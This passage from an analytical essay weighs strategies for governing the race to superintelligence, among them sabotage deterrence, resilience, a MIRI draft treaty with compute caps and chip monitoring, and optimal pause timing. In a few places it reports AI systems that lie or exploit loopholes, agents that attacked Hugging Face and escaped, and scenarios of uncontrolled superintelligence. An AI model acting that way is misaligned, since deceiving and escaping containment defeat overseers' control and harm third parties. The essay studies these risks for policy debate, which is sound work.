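Better protection also reduces the pressure to strike. Suppose a rival's success would do a country 100 units of harm, and sabotaging the project would do the country 40 units of harm through retaliation and risk of war. If the sabotage is sure to work, it is worthwhile once the project has more than a 40% chance of succeeding. If protection halves the harm from the rival's success, sabotage is worthwhile only above 80%, so the country can wait for better information before acting. But this makes MAIM's threat less credible, because the rival will also see that the country has less reason to carry it out. That drawback is acceptable to anyone who cares more about avoiding war than about stopping the project.

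The case for this kind of protection is much weaker if only the rival gains superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja worry less about any particular weapon than about a rival that can invent new ones faster than anyone can respond. Secure water systems and vaccine stockpiles protect against attacks that planners have anticipated. If they removed just 5% of the harm from a superintelligent rival, the threshold above which sabotage is worthwhile would rise only from 40% to 42%.

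Nuclear weapons may limit the harm. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people, would not let a state destroy all of a well-prepared enemy's nuclear weapons at once or block every missile fired in return. Nobody can rehearse such an attack in realistic conditions, and the defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its command systems off any network. Even a state with a huge economic and military lead could not safely invade a nuclear power. Delaney similarly expects that dozens of warheads might survive an attack planned by an early superintelligence.

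I would be cautious about extending this to a mature superintelligence, whose abilities nobody can estimate.

Secure nuclear forces also protect only the countries that have them, and they protect against conquest more than against economic domination or subversion. A superintelligence that escaped its makers' control might not care about retaliation. The claim that protecting society eases the pressure to strike therefore holds well while the rival's lead is small. It depends almost entirely on nuclear forces when the lead is large, and it mostly fails if the threat is an uncontrolled superintelligence.

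Leaders would also have to believe that the protection works. Karl Mueller, in the same volume as Fearon, points out that fear of a disarming strike could lead a government to attack even if such a strike were technically impossible.

### Restraint, assurance and resilience

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND and one of the critics from March 2025, has since proposed an alternative called "Resilient Equilibrium". In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an undated essay apparently from early 2026, he argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because peace then rested on each side's ability to retaliate, which made striking first pointless, while MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first. He also thinks that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

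His plan has four parts. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would gather as much intelligence as it could on the other's progress, and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, each would become more resilient, by protecting its society and by hiding, dispersing and defending its AI infrastructure.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, much sooner in some fields than in others. Discoveries need testing and factories take time to build, so no single moment would give one country complete control. He worries more about a series of separate dangers, such as engineered germs, attacks on infrastructure and AI systems that cause harm on their own. He thought the first might come within months, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits that forecast. Sabotaging a rival's data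 centres would do little about most of these dangers, while resilience would help with all of them.

The plan is weakest if Mazarr is wrong about the pace. He accepts that a single profound threshold could make leaders fear strategic defeat, and that promises alone can't overcome the distrust between the two countries. Delaney adds that the United States could hardly make a binding promise before gaining superintelligence, since nobody could enforce it afterwards. Parts of the plan also conflict. If both countries hide and disperse their data centres, each will know less about the other's progress and will find it hard to believe that it is keeping up. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a hidden, heavily defended race would invite panic.

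Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Their aim is to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes, rather than to win or slow it. This strategy has the advantage of not depending on a promise from Beijing. But Beijing may see these defences as preparation for an American bid for dominance, so Mazarr's assurances would still be useful.

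Protecting society is the part of these plans that conflicts least with MAIM, and a government could start on it without settling the debate over sabotage. Hardening AI projects against attack is a more difficult choice. It makes sense if superintelligence will come gradually and attacks on data centres are the greater danger, but if the transition is sudden, it removes a way to stop a reckless project.

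A shared fear of losing control could give both countries a stronger reason for restraint. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race as a game and finds that adding risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. The threshold formula gives a similar result. Suppose success is worth 3C but has a 30% chance of ending in a loss of control, valued at −3C. The average gain from success falls to 1.2C and the threshold to about 55%, so even a hardened project that rivals could sabotage only 60% of the time would no longer be worth attempting. The risk deters a government only if it believes its own engineers could lose control.

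## Superintelligence: halting it or preparing for it

Governments that feared losing control of superintelligence could go beyond deterring each other and agree that nobody may build it until someone knows how to do so safely. Other researchers put more weight on preparing for the changes that very capable AI would bring, whether or not anyone slows its development.

### The case for a halt

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, called for a prohibition that would last until most scientists agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. People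 could sign it without sharing Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty. A month later, MIRI's governance team published a draft treaty that would put such a prohibition into practice, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025).

Their case starts from how companies make AI models. An automated process sets hundreds of billions of numbers or more, instead of engineers writing the model's behaviour line by line. Nobody can tell from these numbers why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in a new situation, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give it a chosen goal. Developers already struggle with easier problems, since users get round their safeguards and models sometimes lie or exploit loopholes despite efforts to stop them. The hardest problems may appear only in systems so capable that people could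 not recover from a mistake. Trial and error, which Wildavsky trusted for ordinary dangers, would then fail.

This makes a disaster plausible without showing that it is nearly certain. Scher and colleagues do not try to prove near certainty, because they argue that a 10% chance of extinction would be enough to justify halting development. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, 38% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. These opinions measure the risk poorly because the event has no precedent. But governments already impose strict rules on the nuclear industry for dangers that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people.

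### Limits on chips, training and research

Before the current campaign began, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The MIRI draft goes into much more detail about how countries could check on each other.

The proposed agreement aims to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. The United States and China would therefore lead the agreement through an executive council and bring in everyone else with security guarantees, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions.

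The agreement would limit training by the total number of arithmetic operations, known as FLOP:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the work.
- Below 10²², anyone may train a model freely.

Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so no one could train another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

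To enforce the limits, inspectors would need to know where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which are advanced AI chips, would have to be in a monitored facility. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Police and intelligence agencies would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers, and officials would track new ones from the few factories that make them. At first, inspectors would need physical access to check whether chips were running old models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this checking.

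The most controversial part is a ban on research into better training methods. Such research has cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve half of that. At that speed, the largest unmonitored cluster would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations. The table shows how this time would shrink if research continued at its past rate.

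| Years of further research | Operations needed for the same ability | Time on 16 unmonitored chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 4 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 5 months |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 18 days |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 2 days |

After about four years, a model that would now be illegal could be trained with too little computing to need approval. A single discovery could speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

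Toner's objection to restricting AI is that any given capability keeps getting cheaper. The draft agreement would try to stop this fall in cost by restricting the research behind it. That makes it more coherent than a cap on chips alone, but governments would have to police ideas. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and officials could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Interviews are more likely to expose a large secret project than one researcher with a good idea. If AI systems take over the research, as the leading companies expect, inspectors will have to monitor the systems as well as the people.

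If a government openly defied the agreement, members would first impose export controls and sanctions, and could go on to disrupt the project by other means. The agreement would then depend on threats much like those in MAIM, though illegal data centres are easier to recognise than the start of an intelligence recursion.

Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would forgo useful technology, give up the American lead, and create powers that a government could abuse. They reply that the current path is worse for freedom, because one to ten people might end up controlling an obedient superintelligence. That reply is most relevant to people who think AI will be easy to control, whereas MIRI itself thinks a superintelligence built soon would probably not obey anyone.

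### What preparation can save if control is lost

Scher and colleagues also reject the idea that society can simply build defences and adapt. Some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, are much cheaper to use than to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may be ahead for a time. Superintelligence could also invent kinds of weapons that nobody has prepared for. They consider it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against.

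This is a good argument that defences will have gaps, but imperfect defences can still be valuable, like a vaccine that saves half the victims. Partial protection loses its value only if the disaster leaves no survivors, as MIRI expects if people lose control of superintelligence. That is the limiting case of the break-even formula, where any increase in risk is too much.

Most preparation, however, is for other disasters, and it helps only if people stay in control. Suppose losing control would do 100 units of harm and, if people keep control, other disasters would do 6 units on average. Suppose also that preparation prevents 30% of those 6 units. The table shows how much preparation could raise the chance of losing control before it did more harm than good.

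| Chance of losing control | Expected benefit of preparing | Break-even rise in that chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8 units | 1.9 percentage points |
| 10% | 1.6 units | 1.7 percentage points |
| 50% | 0.9 units | 0.9 percentage points |
| 95% | 0.1 units | 0.1 percentage points |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why someone as nearly certain as Yudkowsky and Soares has little interest in preparing for anything else, while someone who puts the chance at 10% could reasonably want both a halt and a lot of preparation.

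### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes the fullest case for broad preparation. MacAskill and Moorhouse take the danger of losing control of AI seriously but think it is one of many. They argue against what they call an "all or nothing" view, in which humanity either fails to align AI (make it pursue the goals people intend) and loses everything, or succeeds and lets AI solve the remaining problems.

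MacAskill and Moorhouse begin with growth rates. AI companies' computing power for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the work each unit of computing can do at a given level of ability grows about tenfold. Together these would let the number of AI "researchers" grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. AI's growth has little effect on total research effort while AI contributes little to it. Once AI contributes as much as people do, which they think fairly likely within one or two decades, the total would grow at nearly the AI rate.

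Doubling the number of researchers does not double the number of discoveries, because the easy ones run out and people working in parallel duplicate each other's work. Allowing for this, "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" estimates that making a century's worth of progress in ten years requires research effort to double every year, a rise of about 1,000-fold. It raises this to 10,000-fold because experiments take time and equipment is scarce. In its conservative projection, training runs stop growing and AI does not speed up its own improvement, yet research effort still grows fivefold a year. Over a decade that is a ten-million-fold increase, about 1,000 times more than necessary.

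The margin is so large that errors in the growth rates barely affect the conclusion. The allowance for experiments is weaker because it is close to a guess. A million more researchers could design a better five-year drug trial, but they couldn't make the patients age faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the average pace could still be very high if mathematics, computing and simulation advanced quickly enough, and that researchers would learn much more from each experiment. They think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, provided there is no agreement to slow down.

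Institutions would not speed up to match. If the events of the past century had happened ten times as fast, the Manhattan Project would have taken about three months to produce the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought the American government would have chosen a much riskier course if it had had only 24 hours to decide.

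### Problems that cannot wait for aligned AI

Preparing for problems other than alignment can be worthwhile even if an aligned superintelligence could eventually handle them, because some could arrive before an AI able to solve them, or become much harder to fix by then. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that other problems can be left to such an AI. They see limited value in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology, which will probably come late.

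| Challenge | Example | Why it may not be possible to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure of power | A leader commands a fully loyal automated army | The leader would also control any later AI that could undo it |
| Destructive weapons | Engineered germs or insect-sized armed drones | They may arrive before good defences |
| Lasting regimes | AI officials preserve a government's values indefinitely | The regime could block any later correction |
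| Damage to public reasoning | AI produces persuasive falsehoods for anyone who wants them | Tools for persuasion may come before trusted tools for checking |
| Digital minds | AI systems may have interests that deserve protection | Early laws set precedents |
| Resources in space | The first country to exploit them gains a permanent lead | Countries may write the rules before superintelligence exists |

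Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China could promise now that whichever gains superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A government would probably prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of all of them. After winning, it would no longer have that reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making the promise credible would be very difficult. Delaney's objection also applies, since nobody could enforce the promise against the winner.

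Other preparations take a long time. Countries need years to negotiate a treaty, and voters usually have to wait years to replace a leader. Many civil servants who do sensitive work still cannot use the best AI models, so they would start learning to use them during a crisis. AI researchers can influence their employers by threatening to quit together, but they will lose most of that power once AI can do their jobs.

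MacAskill and Moorhouse include slowing down among their preparations. A country with a secure lead could pause during the fastest period of AI progress, and mandatory safety tests could reduce the peak speed. They also suggest starting the intelligence explosion earlier. If researchers found the available improvements to algorithms sooner, fewer would remain for AI to exploit all at once. This proposal conflicts with the draft agreement, which would ban that research. Starting earlier also leaves less time to prepare, so it helps only if the slower peak does more good than the lost years of preparation would have.

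### Whether preparing and halting undermine each other

Preparing for superintelligence could make its arrival seem inevitable. MacAskill and Moorhouse avoid this by making the rapid century conditional on a failure to slow down. Fatalism also has other causes. Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he thought it would go on without him, a belief about competitors that has nothing to do with anyone's preparations. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo became more optimistic that people would choose wisely after more than 1,200 AI company employees asked in July 2026 for ways to slow development. But he is only one person, and the employees were preparing for a slowdown, not for life with superintelligence. The climate experiments give some reason to think that how preparations are described matters, since support for emission cuts fell when a text presented the fallback as a complete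 solution.

The two efforts could also compete for skilled people. An expert who spends a year on the legal rights of AI systems cannot spend it designing chip inspections. But far more people are building AI than working on either effort. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a rough count from LinkedIn of about 26,000 employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Persuading 1% of them to work on verification would supply 260 people. Preparation takes people from the campaign for a halt only if they would otherwise have worked on it, and many would more likely have gone to an AI company or a university.

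The worry that preparation gives companies cover has more support. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the employees' request, though OpenAI said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Endorsing the request did not commit either company to changing its speed at the time. Soares objects that words such as "security measures" and "oversight" make the problem sound manageable by ordinary methods, when he thinks both would be useless against an AI that could rapidly improve itself. This evidence shows that companies can support preparation without giving anything up, but not that their support delayed a restriction that governments would otherwise have adopted. OpenAI's pauses after the attack on Hugging Face also suggest that it wanted more than cover.

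Campaigning for a halt could leave institutions unready if the campaign fails. If Soares's criticism leads people to dismiss security and oversight because these cannot stop a superintelligence, they may also neglect these measures for the weaker systems that arrive first, where they can help. The MIRI team avoids this mistake in its draft by proposing to build up to the agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and measures to increase trust between countries, which would be useful even if the later stages never happened.

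In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) describes ways a failed campaign for a pause might affect preparation. If campaigners warn of disaster and none comes, people may ignore later warnings. AI companies might also unite to play down the risks. But politicians who reject a pause might fund safety research as a more acceptable alternative. Bostrom does not estimate how likely these effects are. The 2023 treaty proposal is a small example of work that remained useful after failing politically. No government adopted it, but the later draft develops the same approach.

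### The request for tools to slow down

The employees published their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included senior executives, among them Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

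They warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that AI could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development.

The problem is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does best by racing whatever its rivals do, although all of them might prefer that everyone slowed down. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Each company is better off racing in either case, so both race and gain 1. If an inspector can catch a company that races and fine it 2, racing against a rival that slows down yields only 2, so each company does better to slow down if it expects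 the other to. An agreement therefore needs inspections and penalties, which take time to set up.

Mowshowitz supports the statement for this reason and stresses that people can agree to build these tools while disagreeing about when to use them. Dean Ball, who leads work on strategic futures at OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would be necessary but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one. Jason Wolfe, also at OpenAI, wanted to start with more openness in the United States about training, the pace of progress and the use of models inside companies.

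By the LinkedIn count, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The signatories' seniority gives the statement more weight than their numbers alone would, but it also means some of the people asking for help could slow their own companies. They can reasonably answer that a company that slowed down alone would lose its lead to a less careful rival, though that answer becomes less convincing if they never agree to a binding commitment.

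Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying that companies might have to pace AI development to give "enough time for society to harden" around new capabilities. The companies would then be deliberately lengthening Toner's adaptation buffer.

In September Amodei called for an extra year or two in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace of progress, and seeking international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This demands more of the companies than signing a statement, but it concerns monitoring and does not slow anyone down.

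How much an extra two years would help depends on when they come. If they stretch a century of progress from 10 years to 12, the average pace falls by only a sixth, and institutions remain far behind. If they come before the rapid period, governments have two years to prepare while progress is still at its ordinary pace. Even then, a treaty that takes four years to negotiate will be only half finished unless negotiations have already begun.

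### How long a delay is worth having

Bostrom's paper considers what people alive today could lose if superintelligence is delayed. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a patient deciding whether to have dangerous surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If launching it carries a chance x of killing everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when

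(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. But the comparison is between launching now and never launching, and few supporters of a halt want a permanent one. When Bostrom includes the option of waiting while safety improves, launching at such a high risk is usually no longer the best choice.

A simplified version of that model shows why. Let m be the yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes, 1 in 40, and let s be the yearly rate at which safety research reduces the risk from AI. Ignoring the value of the years people live while they wait, waiting pays until the risk falls to

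m / (m + s)

The table applies this to a system that starts with a 50% chance of killing everyone.

| Time for safety research to halve the risk | Risk at which to stop waiting | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2% | 2.4 years |
| 2 years | 7% | 5.8 years |
| 5 years | 15% | 8.6 years |
| 20 years | 42% | 5.1 years |
| 50 years | 64% | None |

A long wait is unnecessary if research is very fast and nearly useless if it is very slow, as Bostrom also finds. In his full models, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high. These models also account for a preference for earlier benefits, a better quality of life after superintelligence, and a reluctance to gamble with the years people already expect to have.

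The result depends heavily on leaving out future generations. If extinction would also prevent countless later lives, a long delay does little harm by comparison, and Bostrom notes that his own earlier work reached that conclusion. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls *Optimal timing for superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent". In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic said the calculation had almost no relevance to policy. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's moral standpoint all things considered, but that it might be part of a better one. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it also means that nobody should read the 97% as an acceptable level of risk.

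Bostrom disagrees with MIRI about when to pause and for how long. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers have an AGI to study, so under many of his assumptions the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. The pause could be shorter if the system passed safety tests and longer if it failed them.

Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier because a dangerous model is much harder to control once it exists. Governments would then have to monitor everyone running models as well as everyone training them. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July supports this caution, because Bostrom's plan depends on keeping a far more capable system contained while people study it. MIRI's plan requires learning enough about such systems without building one, and Bostrom is right that this would probably be slower.

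### Authority before rules

In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock propose preparing governments to act without deciding in advance what they should do. They assume that transformative AI may arrive within about 15 years, that its benefits will probably exceed its risks, and that nobody yet knows the best way to govern it. They want governments to avoid restrictive rules for now but spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate later. Their measures include reporting requirements for AI companies, protection for whistleblowers, information sharing between allied governments, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly.

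They reject a strict precautionary principle, which would forbid AI development until someone proved it safe. Restrictions in democracies might leave the work to authoritarian states, and AI might help prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. They also doubt that governments can write good rules for technology that does not exist yet. A 1992 American law on home audio recording was almost obsolete as soon as it passed, because personal computers replaced the devices it covered.

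Their case for building capacity is strong, but they overstate how much money it justifies. They argue that spending is worthwhile even if there is a 95% chance that the money will be wasted. The stakes are so large that this may be true of almost any measure considered alone, but a government has a limited number of experts and officials, so it has to choose between measures.

Their plan also leaves the hardest decision for later. They expect governments to regulate once the need becomes clear, but MIRI warns that nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous. Even a government with good information and legal powers may hesitate, as OpenAI's staff did when they received alarms but let the tests continue. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a trigger in advance, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. This would make optionality more useful, because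 officials would have to justify doing nothing after the trigger was reached.

Many of the same preparations would help whether or not governments decide on a halt.

| Preparation | Use in a halt | Use without a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Records of where AI chips are | Inspectors can find illegal training | Officials know who could build the most capable models |
| Reporting rules and whistleblower protection | Governments learn of secret research | Governments get earlier warning of dangerous systems |
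| Definitions that officials can update | Training limits keep up with new methods | Safety rules do not become obsolete |
| A forum for American and Chinese inspectors | Each country can check the other's compliance | Each is less likely to misread the other's projects |
| Plans for unemployment and concentrated power | Governments have work to do during the halt | Society is readier when the changes come |

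Legal authority is especially important for an agreement between companies. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, one of the signatories, pointed out that a coordinated slowdown could raise antitrust problems. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. On 4 September, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. They thought coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. State lawmakers can put pressure on companies, but federal competition law would still apply to any agreement they made.

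Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a federal bill that would bring in independent verifiers. The text did not require companies to follow the verifiers' recommendations, but an aide to one of its sponsors said the version they planned to introduce would. That requirement would give the verifiers legal power to demand changes. The bill would also override state laws on AI development for three years. If Congress dropped the requirement but kept the override, the country could end up with less authority to slow AI than it had before the bill.

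### Ending a halt

A halt also needs a plan for ending it. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions they propose once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that the researchers' methods work, and strong controls on misuse are in place. A single, internationally monitored project could then proceed cautiously. Governments might also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first. MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of challenges could serve as an agenda for the halt.

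Vague conditions for ending a pause can make it last too long or end too soon. Bostrom fears that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban because officials always find another reason to wait. But if the conditions are easy to meet formally, leaders who want to resume the race can declare them met prematurely. A more useful plan would specify which tests a system has to pass, who runs them, and what happens if the American and Chinese inspectors disagree.

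Even a successful halt could be followed by a sudden jump in AI capability. The draft lets factories continue to make AI chips under supervision. If the world's stock of AI computing power grew 2.5-fold a year during a five-year halt, it would end up almost 100 times as large. Once the halt ended, developers could immediately train far bigger models, and the jump in capability might be more dangerous than steady progress would have been. If the ban on algorithm research held, it would prevent a second jump from better methods. Governments could reduce the danger by raising the training limit in steps and testing the new models at each step.

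Scher and colleagues recognise that the halt might fail before its conditions are met. If leaders suspected a secret project in another country, they might have to choose between trusting the agreement and restarting their own project. They would make that choice more safely if security research and preparations for misuse had continued during the halt.

Bostrom warns that a badly enforced halt could move work to less careful countries or to military programmes exempt from the rules, where outsiders would see less of it. A halt strict enough to prevent this might need a surveillance system that later governments could abuse. These risks are reasons to design the inspections carefully and to cover military projects. They count against any halt only if no workable inspections exist, and few governments have tried to develop them.

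### Positions in Washington and Beijing

A halt would need the agreement of the United States and China, and neither government is close to giving it. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, the two countries were not concerned enough about superintelligence to stop. CBS News reported in September 2026 that President Trump had said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". That month, he and Xi agreed to a dialogue in which the two countries can discuss AI. They could use it to compare methods of inspecting data centres without first agreeing to slow down.

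That would be close to what the employees asked for in July. It would also show whether inspectors can verify training limits without learning the secrets of the models they inspect. Chinese officials have little reason to admit American inspectors to a data centre if they think the inspectors are mainly there to spy, and American companies have the same worry about China.
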